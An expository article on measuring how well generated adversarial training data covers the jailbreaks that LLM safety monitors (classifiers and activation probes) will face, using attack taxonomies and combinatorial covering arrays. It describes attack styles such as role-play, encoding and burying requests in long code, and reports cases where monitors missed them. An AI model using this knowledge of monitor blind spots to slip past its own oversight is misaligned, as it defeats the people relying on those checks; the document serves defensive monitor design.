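# Measuring how well synthetic adversarial training data covers the attacks a safety monitor will face

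## How monitors are trained on generated attacks, and three meanings of coverage

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags harmful use. Companies run monitors alongside large language models because users find *jailbreaks*, prompts worded or arranged so that a model trained to refuse harmful requests answers anyway. When a monitor flags a conversation, the company can cut off the answer, steer the model towards a safe reply, or send the conversation to a slower and more accurate check. An *attack* is an input, or series of inputs, meant to obtain harmful help without setting off the monitor.

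Monitors learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Developers have few real attacks to use as examples, so they have a language model write more, sometimes hundreds of thousands. How well the monitor works depends partly on whether the generated attacks resemble the ones people will try. This resemblance is usually called "coverage", but the term has at least three meanings.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and activation probes

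One way to build a monitor is to *fine-tune* an existing language model, which means training it further, on labelled conversations so that it gives each one a harm score. The monitor is itself a language model, so running it is expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic estimated that a pair of fine-tuned classifiers, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded.

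An *activation probe* needs much less computation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies the activations x by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1: p = σ(w · x + b). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put the computation for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model of 4 billion parameters, small by current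 standards, would need about 8 billion operations per token.

Companies now tend to use both kinds of monitor. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes using probes first and a model-based reviewer second on the company's internal traffic. The two kinds of monitor can share training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the generated conversations they had used for the fine-tuned classifiers. A gap in the shared data can therefore affect both stages.

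### Why developers generate the attacks

Checkervarty (2026) observes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarcest for the things one most wants to monitor. Few users ask for help with a chemical weapon, and somebody would have to find their conversations among all the others and label them. Paying people to attack the system is slow. When Anthropic offered bounties for defeating an early version of its classifiers, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. By comparison, the training and test data behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available monitor, contain 440,545 harmful records, all produced by a generation pipeline.

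Generating examples is also faster than collecting them by hand. Sharma and colleagues could respond to a weakness by rewriting their description of harmful content and generating new examples. The drawback is that the training set then depends on what the developers thought to ask for and what the generating model wrote in response.

### The Constitutional Classifiers pipeline

The method that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 begins with a constitution, a plain-language list of categories of content to block and categories to allow. Anthropic's short announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories range from acquiring and producing the most tightly controlled chemicals to turning them into weapons and evading controls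 on their sale. The harmless categories include ordinary chemistry, such as batteries and fireworks, and everyday requests, such as a film review. They also include phishing scams and counterfeit money, because the monitor is only for chemical weapons and should learn to ignore other kinds of wrongdoing.

Next, a language model writes queries across the categories. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to be helpful without any training to refuse. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second model is prompted to remove any refusals. Refusals labeled as harmful answers would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

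The queries at this stage are mostly plain requests. The third step, augmentation, adds most of the variety that a coverage measurement has to count. It rewrites the queries while keeping their meaning, by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the instructions that precede the conversation, and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes, so a request about purifying a restricted chemical might reappear in French, inside a role-play, or both.

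Automated red teaming, the fourth step, produces new attacks as well as rewritten old ones. (*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses.) The developers give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, along with forbidden queries from the earlier steps, and ask it to devise attacks. For attacks that are very long or spread over several turns, the model first writes a template, and further calls to the model fill it in. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attacks can make the classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They left this step out for their chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too close to the harmful categories.

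Finally, the developers add benign text that did not come from the constitution, including queries written by contractors. Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the harmless examples generated from the constitution and found that including those examples had improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because developers set the score threshold for flagging so that harmless conversations pass. If a monitor confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, its threshold has to be high, and real attacks then score below it. In HaloGuard 1.0's data, 47.9% of the records are harmless prompts close to a harmful category, 35.0% are harmful, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts.

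The classifiers then learn from all of this. The output classifier gives a new score at every token, so the system can stop an answer before it is complete. The input classifier is also trained to block attempts to set up a code or otherwise disguise the answer, whatever the content. Nobody could list every cipher, and this rule avoids the need to cover each one in the training data.

Later developers have used a different mix of training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at the company Reflection AI to detect help with cyberattacks. Of their 52,387 training conversations, 53% came from deployment, 33% from automated red teaming and 14% from outside vendors. A language model split each conversation into chunks and labelled each chunk, which gave over a million labelled chunks. The developers did not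 treat a conversation as harmful just because its starting objective was, since the model might have refused.

### How to measure detection

Suppose a monitor gives four attacks the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and gives five harmless conversations the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. If it flags everything above 0.50, it catches three of the four attacks, a *true-positive rate* of 75%, and misses one, a *miss rate* of 25%. It also flags one of the five harmless conversations, a *false-alarm rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but doubles the miss rate to 50%.

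A miss rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. The prototype that Anthropic opened to bounty hunters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a monitor that strict will stop many attacks regardless of its training data. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their later classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

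Researchers who want a single number for all thresholds use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The attacks at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all five harmless conversations, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no company would use. On one set of single requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC (0.962) than three language models acting as classifiers, but all three did better than the probe at false-alarm rates below 10%.

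All of these are averages, and an average can hide the failure that matters most. Suppose a test has twenty styles of attack in equal numbers, and a monitor catches every attack in nineteen styles and none in the twentieth. It misses 5% of attacks, the same as a monitor that misses one attack in twenty at random. But the first monitor is far worse to rely on, because anyone who discovers the twentieth style can ask whatever they like. Sharma and colleagues call such a technique a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They single out universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon would need correct answers to many questions in a row and could not tell which answers were wrong. This is a good reason to count and test each kind of attack separately.

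### Three meanings of coverage

A developer needs a list of the kinds of attack, which might describe them by properties such as language, format and style, and name the possible values of each. "The data cover the attacks" can then mean that every listed combination of values is *present* in the training set, which anyone with the data can check by counting, without training a monitor. It can also mean that the trained monitor *detects* new examples of every listed kind, which takes a test on attacks that were not in the training set. Or it can mean that the list is *complete*, so that it includes whatever real attackers do. This last claim needs evidence from outside the list, so work on the data or the monitor alone can't settle it.

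Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. One property of an attack is its format, which here has three values: a short prompt, a conversation that starts innocently and escalates over several turns, and a very long prompt that places the harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. The probes' standard training data contained the first two formats but not the third.

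For a developer whose list held only short and multi-turn attacks, these data would have passed a check for presence. Yet the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of multi-turn ones. They had deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, as data from real use would, so part of the gap may reflect differences between training and test attacks of the same format. Such differences are usually why presence doesn't lead to detection, because the monitor faces multi-turn attacks other than those in its training set.

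Another design, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. If the list had held only short prompts, a developer who thought a 10.0% miss rate acceptable could have reported that the monitor detected every kind of attack on the list. An attacker could have exploited this simply by pasting a lot of code around the request. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data, the miss rate on long attacks fell to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much and the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 1.2%.

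A monitor can detect kinds of attacks that its training data lack. The selected probe had seen no long prompts in training either, but it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, because it scores short stretches of text separately and takes the highest score. Including a kind of attack in the training data is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting it. Counting what the training set contains is a quick way to find gaps, but only testing the trained monitor can show which gaps matter.

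Completeness is the hardest of the three to test, and developers have mostly approached it indirectly. Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 test attacks from techniques and transformations that they kept out of the augmentation step. In their automated tests, which included attacks of this sort, the model blocked over 95% of attempts with classifiers and 14% without them. This is stronger evidence of completeness than a test on familiar styles. However, the monitor's developers chose the unfamiliar techniques themselves, and an outside team found a universal jailbreak within a week of Anthropic opening a public demonstration in February 2025.

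Alfano and colleagues chose the starting objectives for their generated attacks to cover the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real intruders do, and in HackTricks, a public collection of hacking methods. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. They then replayed attacks that an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had used successfully against the unmonitored model. The probe reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded and went unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack still got past it. Gray Swan's attacker had chosen the replayed attacks without any feedback from the probe, which a persistent human attacker might well have.

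## Listing the attack space: factors, values and forbidden combinations

Developers use factors and values to list the attacks a monitor should catch. A *factor* is a way attacks differ, such as language, and a *value* is one setting of it, such as French. A few factors with a few values each can describe thousands of kinds of attack, which together make up the *attack space*.

The method comes from combinatorial testing, in which software engineers test chosen combinations of input values. Borazjany, Ghandehari and colleagues (2013) point out that how well such testing works depends largely on how well the engineers describe the possible inputs. This applies to monitors too, because a property missing from the list will be missing from every check based on it.

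### Finding the factors

Pezzè and Young (2007) describe a software testing procedure called category partition. The tester breaks the specification into features and identifies the characteristics of each input. The tester then chooses values for each characteristic, including unusual and erroneous ones, and states which combinations of values can't occur.

A monitor's closest thing to a specification is the company's usage policy, which supplies the forbidden topics. The policy usually contains little about how attackers word their requests, so the other factors have to come from past incidents, red-team reports and published taxonomies. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort jailbreaks into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They started from earlier taxonomies and refined the result using 1,364 conversations in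 which 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model.

Published taxonomies also include attacks that users of a particular system can't carry out. The survey *SoK* (2025) lists techniques that edit a model's weights, which users of a hosted chatbot can't access. Developers should drop such entries but record what they dropped. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry test of how well language models resist jailbreaks and states that the test leaves out multi-turn attacks, images and systems that use tools, among other things.

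Maple and colleagues also separate the harm an attacker wants from the technique used to get it, since any technique can be used for any harm. If "role-play" and "weapons" were values of the same factor, you couldn't record a role-play about weapons as both. More generally, two properties belong in different factors if one attack can have both.

This rule also helps identify factors that are too vague. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates unsafe prompts for testing language models, has a factor called "style" with the values slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions. A misspelled role-play in slang has three of these values at once. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) extended ASTRAL's list and made slang a separate factor, with the values formal, neutral and slangy.

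For deciding how finely to divide a factor, NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency, recommends grouping inputs so that swapping one member of a group for another wouldn't change the test result. Its example is a program that grants access according to the time of day. The rules change at 9 am and 5 pm, so the 1,440 minutes of the day need only three values. The guide also advises using at most eight to ten values per factor, because the number of tests grows steeply with the number of values.

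The access program's written rules show where to divide each factor into values. A trained monitor has no such rules, so developers have to guess where its behaviour changes and check the guess later.

*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* calls enumerating attack types and collecting examples of each "expensive and infeasible". It instead has a language model propose new subtypes of toxic text and rewrite existing examples to fit them. That objection is a good reason not to call a list finished, but the proposed subtypes are useful candidates for new values to add to it.

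### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a monitor on an assistant that can read uploaded files and retrieve web pages. Its developers settle on six factors.

| Factor | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 6 | Six areas the usage policy forbids, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud |
| Form of request | 5 | Plain question; role-play; fiction; claimed professional purpose; claimed permission to ignore the rules |
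| Rendering of the text | 5 | Standard English; another widely used language; a rarely written language; misspelled English; encoded English |
| Conversation structure | 3 | One short message; gradual escalation over several turns; a request inside a very long text |
| Form of output | 4 | Explanation; numbered instructions; computer code; edited version of a text the attacker supplies |
| Channel of arrival | 3 | Typed message; uploaded file; retrieved web page |

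Choosing one value for every factor gives 6 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 5,400 full combinations. That is a lot to generate and test, especially with several examples of each, so developers often count smaller combinations. A *pair* is a choice of values for two of the factors, such as fiction with encoded English. To count the pairs, take each factor in turn and multiply its number of values by the total number of values in the factors below it:

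- topic: 6 × (5 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 3) = 120
- form of request: 5 × (5 + 3 + 4 + 3) = 75
- rendering: 5 × (3 + 4 + 3) = 50
- conversation structure: 3 × (4 + 3) = 21
- form of output: 4 × 3 = 12

The total is 278 pairs.

The same numbers give the count of triples, which fix the values of three factors. The 6 topics combine with the 158 pairs among the other five factors to give 948 triples. The 5 forms of request combine with the 83 pairs among the four factors below them to give 415. The 5 renderings combine with the 33 pairs among the three factors below them to give 165, and the 3 conversation structures combine with the 12 pairs from the last two factors to give 36. The total is 1,564.

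The rendering factor breaks the rule about vague factors, since an attacker can write misspelled French, which fits two of its values at once. The developers could replace it with two factors of three values each: language (English, another widely used language, a rarely written one) and disguise (none, misspelling, encoding). The number of full combinations would rise by 80%, from 5,400 to 9,720, but the number of pairs by only 11%, from 278 to 308. A developer who works with pairs can split vague factors with little extra work. The example keeps the single factor to keep the numbers small.

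### Forbidden combinations

Some combinations can't occur. For example, if the assistant retrieves at most one web page per conversation, an attack that arrives in a web page can't escalate over several turns. This rule removes one pair, leaving 277. It also removes the 20 triples that contain that pair, one for each value of the other four factors, and 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 600 full combinations. If the developers don't record the rule, either their data will always appear to lack an impossible pair, or a language model will generate a meaningless example to fill the gap.

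Developers should state which combinations are forbidden before choosing which attacks to generate. NIST's guide illustrates why with a program that must run on different operating systems, browsers and other components. Ten tests covered every pair of components, but two of them put Internet Explorer on systems where it doesn't run. Deleting those two tests would also have removed the only test of Linux with the network protocol IPv6. When the testers gave the rule about Internet Explorer to the software that chose the tests, it produced nine valid tests that covered every possible pair.

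NIST also lets testers rule out combinations they consider unnecessary. Excluding these is riskier for a monitor, because attackers look for what developers thought unlikely. Sorokin and colleagues used constraints when testing a car's navigation assistant, so that a request for a repair shop, for example, could not also specify a type of food. They set no constraints in their safety tests, because they saw no clear conflicts between values and didn't want to introduce bias. The worked example also allows every combination, so its counts stay at 5,400, 278 and 1,564.

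Other combinations are possible but make poor tests. Foegen (2021) studied how programs handle invalid input and describes a masking effect, in which one invalid value hides other faults. For example, a program that rejects a form because of an impossible date may never reach the code that handles the address. The same can happen with a monitor that blocks every attempt to set up a code, as Anthropic's input classifier does. If it flags an encoded role-play, the developers can't tell whether it would have caught the role-play alone, so they also need to test role-play in plain text.

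### Harmless near-neighbours

Developers also need to list harmless conversations that resemble attacks. Otherwise the monitor may learn to flag the technique instead of the harm. For example, if every encoded text in the training data is harmful, the monitor will do very well on encoded attacks but also raise a false alarm when a student asks for help with a cipher puzzle.

Maple and colleagues saw what may be a related effect in language models. Across eight models, jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. These three may have been refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have misunderstood the disguised requests, or that the automated judges made mistakes.

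The same factors can describe the near-neighbours. For each forbidden topic, the developers choose the closest permitted one, such as defending a network instead of attacking it, or recognising fraud instead of committing it. The other five factors stay the same, which gives another 5,400 combinations and 278 pairs. Comparing the attacks with the near-neighbours shows which values appear mostly in attacks. A company may block some values outright, as Anthropic did with codes. Its monitor then doesn't need to let harmless examples of those values through, but the developers should record this in the list.

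### What published lists have found

Of the three best-known lists, ASTRAL's is a grid like the worked example, SAGE-RT's is a tree of topics, and h4rm3l's is a set of building blocks that can be chained together. ASTRAL, SAGE-RT and h4rm3l all measured whether language models gave harmful answers, not whether monitors flagged the requests, so their results are better evidence about which factors to list than about what a given monitor will miss.

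ASTRAL crosses 14 topics with 6 styles and 5 persuasion techniques, which makes 420 combinations. Ugarte and colleagues generated three prompts for each and sent all 1,260 to seven language models released in 2023 and 2024. The prompts drew nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the same number of prompts taken at random from an existing dataset. Much of the variation came from style. In one version of the test, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 153 of the 210 role-play prompts but to only 10 of the 210 in slang. Persuasion mattered much less, with each technique drawing between 39 and 61 unsafe answers from 252 prompts. On Llama 2, however, role-play drew no unsafe answers, so a developer who had tested only that model might have dropped the most productive style. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how testers also used ASTRAL on that newer model before its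 release.

Sorokin and colleagues measured how many more kinds of failure a longer list of factors finds. They expanded ASTRAL's list to eight factors, including politeness and several kinds of typing error, which gave 5,600 combinations. They pooled the failures found by every method they tried and grouped similar ones. Depending on the model under test, prompts from ASTRAL's original list found failures in 56% to 93% of the groups. Tests chosen from the longer list to cover every combination of values for any four factors found failures in 88% to 96%, and tests picked from it at random did so in 89% to 96%.

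This suggests that the contents of the list mattered more than how the testers chose from it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the longer list, because most of the methods that contributed failures to the pool had used it. In a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) found that how testers choose matters more when the aim is to find as many failures as possible. Searches guided by earlier results found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly every setting.

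Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, concentrated on the topic factor. They began with an existing taxonomy of 6 broad categories and 32 sub-categories, but some sub-categories were catch-alls labelled "other", which hid narrower topics. A language model divided the 32 into 320 narrow categories, and another model wrote articles and social media posts about them. Extracting questions from these texts revealed subtasks that nobody had listed, and the final set of 51,000 prompts covered over 1,500 topics. Kumar and colleagues also varied the type of request and found that coding tasks and stories worked best.

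Their results show how much a score can depend on how narrow the categories are. They counted a category as broken if at least one prompt in it drew a harmful answer. With the same 3,000 prompts, Llama-3-8B failed in 100% of the broad categories, 90.63% of the sub-categories and 20.79% of the 279 narrow categories tested. Most of this difference could arise simply because broader categories contained more prompts, with an average of 500 per broad category, 94 per sub-category and 11 per narrow category. If every prompt had the same 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed in over 99.9% of broad categories, about 85% of sub-categories and about 20% of narrow ones. A report that gives only one of the three figures could therefore mislead readers about how safe the model is.

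A detailed tree also makes the number of pairs grow quickly. With 320 topics instead of 6, the worked example would have 6,558 pairs. A developer could avoid this by keeping the six broad topics as values and picking a random narrow topic within the chosen broad topic each time a model writes an attack.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack as a short program that applies a sequence of changes to a request. These changes, called primitives, include translating the text, encoding it and wrapping it in a role-play. Unlike a grid, this scheme can record the order of the changes and allows any number of them. The number of possible attacks grows quickly. Ten primitives in chains of up to three, with no repeats, give 10 + 90 + 720 = 820 attacks before counting different topics.

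Doumbouya and colleagues had a language model write new chains and kept those that worked. The model generated 15,891 attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40% against their target model. The estimates made during the search were rough because each was based on five requests, so two successes were enough to reach 40%. The attacks that worked best against one model rarely worked as well against the others. The search did significantly worse when it had only two general-purpose primitives instead of the full set of named techniques. This is some evidence that it helps to have people name the techniques in advance, even when a machine combines them.

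### Testing the list

A list is useful only if different people would describe the same attack in the same way. To check, two people or two models can tag a sample of attacks independently. Some of their agreement will be luck, so researchers often use Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa (κ), which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of attacks and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

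In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted jailbreak prompts by the type of cyberattack they asked for. The models agreed well on precise categories such as phishing and password cracking (κ of at least 0.60), but less on malware (κ of 0.37), which overlaps with several other categories. They also agreed well on attacks using USB devices. Two people who checked the prompts in that category agreed with each other 97.2% of the time, but the models' majority label never matched either person's. Because models can agree with each other and still disagree with people, developers should compare a model's tags with people's on a sample before having it tag hundreds of thousands of training examples.

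Finer lists can also be harder to apply. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of instructions hidden in material that AI agents read, measured agreement between two annotators as the number of labels they shared divided by the number that either had used. Agreement was 0.96 for broad classes of technique, 0.90 for individual techniques and 0.84 for more than a hundred sub-techniques. If taggers can't tell two values apart, counts of those values will be unreliable, and it is usually better to merge the values or define them more sharply.

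Developers can also tag a fresh batch of real attacks and count how many fit none of the values for some factor. If 14 out of 200 (7%) don't fit, the true share, allowing for chance, is probably between 4% and 11%. The batch has to be new to the people who wrote the list. Giarrusso and colleagues refined their taxonomy on the same conversations they then labelled, so a good fit there would prove little. A batch taken from conversations the monitor flagged leaves out every attack the monitor missed, and those are the most likely to be unfamiliar.

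Some attacks fit the list even though the list lacks the property that makes them work. A new trick might be tagged "plain question", "standard English" and "one short message", and nobody would notice that anything was missing. One warning sign is that the monitor easily catches some attacks with a given value but consistently misses others with the same value.

Developers can follow this up by splitting the value and comparing miss rates. Suppose the list had a single value for languages other than English, and the monitor missed 40 of 400 such attacks, or 10%. Splitting the value shows that the monitor missed 4 of 200 attacks in widely used languages (2%) and 36 of 200 in rarely written ones (18%), so the two groups need separate values. If each group had only 20 attacks, a difference between one miss and three could easily be due to chance.

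Whether a factor is worth listing can depend on the monitor. Of the probes that Kramár and colleagues trained without long prompts, one missed most very long attacks and another caught nearly all of them. A developer who had tested only the second probe might have seen little reason to list length as a factor. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison whenever they retrain or replace the monitor.

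### Every percentage depends on the list

Even when a list passes these tests, coverage measures only the share of listed combinations that the data contain. Suppose a training set for the worked example contains all 278 pairs, so its coverage of pairs is 100%. The developers then realise that attackers can also send images, and add a seventh factor with two values, text and image. Each of the 26 existing values forms a pair with each of the two new ones, which adds 52 pairs for a total of 330. The training set is all text, so it contains only 26 of the new pairs. Its coverage drops to 304 out of 330, or 92%, although the data and the monitor have not changed. With five kinds of media instead of two, it would drop to 304 out of 408, or 75%. Developers can also raise the figure without adding data, by merging values or deleting a factor that their data cover badly.

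## Choosing which combinations to generate: pairwise testing and covering arrays

The worked example has 5,400 full combinations but only 278 pairs of values. Every attack has a value for all six factors, so it contains 15 pairs, one for each way of choosing two of the six factors. For instance, a typed role-play about fraud in misspelled English pairs role-play with fraud and fraud with misspelled English. A developer can cover every pair with a few dozen attacks by choosing ones that share as few pairs as possible. Software engineers call this *pairwise testing* and the list of cases a *covering array*.

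### What a covering array is

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) is a table with N rows and k columns, where each row is a test and each column is a factor with v possible values. For any t columns, all v^t combinations of their values appear in at least one row. The number t is the array's *strength*, so pairwise testing uses strength 2. If the factors have different numbers of values, the array must contain every combination that any t columns can form.

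A small array is easy to build by hand. For example, three factors might be language (English or French), form (plain question or role-play) and length (short or long). They have eight full combinations and 12 pairs of values, but four rows can cover every pair. Rows 1 and 2 are an English plain question and an English role-play, and rows 3 and 4 are the same forms in French. Each language and each form must appear with both lengths. If row 1 is short, row 2 has to be long because it is also in English, and row 3 has to be long because it is also a plain question. Row 4 then has to be short, because row 3 is the other French row and row 2 is the other role-play.

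| Row | Language | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Plain question | Short |
| 2 | English | Role-play | Long |
| 3 | French | Plain question | Long |
| 4 | French | Role-play | Short |

Each row contains three pairs, and the four rows together contain each of the 12 pairs exactly once. Covering every pair takes at least four rows, because language and form alone make four pairs and each row can contain only one of them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use the same pattern to test software on two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols.

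In an *orthogonal array*, every combination appears equally often. Experimenters used these arrays for decades before software engineers adopted them. *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (Kuhn, 2016) points out that many sets of factors have no suitable orthogonal array. A covering array always exists, because it may repeat some combinations more than others.

### How algorithms build larger arrays

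Most generators are greedy, meaning that at each step they choose whatever covers the most missing combinations. Some, such as AETG, build one row at a time, while IPOG, the algorithm in NIST's free generator ACTS, adds one factor at a time.

Suppose we want to add a fourth factor to the table, the channel, with the values typed and file. This creates 12 new pairs. IPOG first extends the existing rows:

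- Row 1 becomes typed, which covers three new pairs.
- Row 2 becomes a file, because that covers three new pairs and typed would cover only two.
- Row 3 would cover two new pairs either way. Say it becomes typed.
- Row 4 becomes a file, which covers two new pairs instead of one.

Two pairs are still missing, a typed role-play and a plain question in a file. No single row can contain both, so IPOG adds a row for each, bringing the total to six. The new rows can use any language and length, and choosing these at random adds some variety.

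Five rows would have been enough. If row 1 is typed and rows 2 to 4 are files, a fifth row, a long typed role-play in French, completes the array. IPOG doesn't find this solution whichever way it breaks the tie at row 3. Even if it made row 3 a file, it would then make row 4 typed, because that would cover two new pairs and a file would cover only one. For two-valued factors, the size of the smallest possible pairwise array is known. Serra and colleagues explain that N rows are enough for at most C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. So four rows can handle up to three factors, five rows up to four, and six rows up to ten.

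A generator handles forbidden combinations by removing them from the list it has to cover and avoiding any value that would put one in a row. It also has to work out which other combinations the rules exclude. For example, if every attack in a file is long and every long attack is in English, then a French attack in a file is impossible, although neither rule alone excludes it. Forbidden pairs also make the smallest array much harder to find. Serra and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This rarely matters in practice, since a few unnecessary rows add little work. Besides ACTS, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists PICT and CASA among the available generators.

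The size of an array grows roughly as v^t × log k, where v is the number of values per factor, t is the strength, and k is the number of factors. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values or increasing the strength requires many. Kuhn gives the example of a system with 34 on-off switches, which has about 17 billion settings. Covering every combination of settings for any three switches takes 33 tests, and for any four it takes 85.

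### Thirty attacks for all pairs, 150 for all triples

The full list in the six-factor example has 5,400 attacks. Topic has six values, and form of request and rendering have five each. Topic and form make 6 × 5 = 30 pairs, and each attack has only one topic and one form, so covering all the pairs takes at least 30 attacks. Topic, form and rendering make 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 triples, so covering all the triples takes at least 150 attacks.

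Thirty is enough, and the array is simple to construct. With the values of each factor numbered from 0, the topic i and the form j each run from 0 to 4, which gives 25 rows. The other four columns hold the remainders of i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j after division by 5. Because 5 is prime, any two columns determine i and j, so any two columns contain all 25 pairs. Rendering has five values and can use its column unchanged. Form of output has four values, and conversation structure and channel have three each, so some numbers in their columns are too high, but these can be replaced with any value the factor does have without losing any pairs.

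Only the pairs with the sixth topic are missing. Five more rows with that topic can include every value of the other factors, because none of them has more than five, which brings the total to 30 rows. Triples work the same way. A standard array of 125 rows covers all triples of six five-valued factors, and 25 more rows cover the triples with the sixth topic, for a total of 150.

An array this small leaves out most triples. Each row contains 20, so 30 rows can contain at most 600 of the 1,564, or 38%. Each pair of topic and form also appears in only one row, so deleting any row leaves a pair uncovered.

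For training data, keeping the number of rows small is often unnecessary. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of attacks, and 300 attacks drawn uniformly at random from the full list would include any given pair with a probability of over 99.99%. A covering array is more useful when each case takes a lot of work, such as a long conversation that an expert has to write or check. It can also serve as a schedule for generation, since a model may not sample combinations evenly without one.

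Random selection can do well in testing too, as it did when Sorokin and colleagues compared it with four-way coverage. Kuhn describes a somewhat better result for covering arrays in a search for settings that make a simulated computer network lock up. An array of 752 tests covering all four-way combinations found 14 such settings, while the same number of random tests found between 10 and 13 on average. An array of 28 tests covering all pairs found none, and 28 random tests found less than one on average.

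### How many factors a software failure involves

Covering all pairs or triples is only worthwhile if most failures depend on a few factors. Nobody had studied how often failures involved more than two factors until researchers at NIST began counting in about 1999. NIST's guide collects the results for six kinds of software. For each number of factors, the table shows the percentage of failures that involve that many or fewer.

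| Software | Evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 product recalls | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mozilla web browser | 194 bug reports | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache web server | 171 bug reports | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 329 error reports | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security software | Products in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
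| Aircraft collision avoidance | Faults inserted by researchers | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

*An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) reports the browser and server figures, and *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo) reports the NASA figures. Pairwise testing could have found nearly all the medical-device failures but only about half of those in the collision-avoidance software. No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it.

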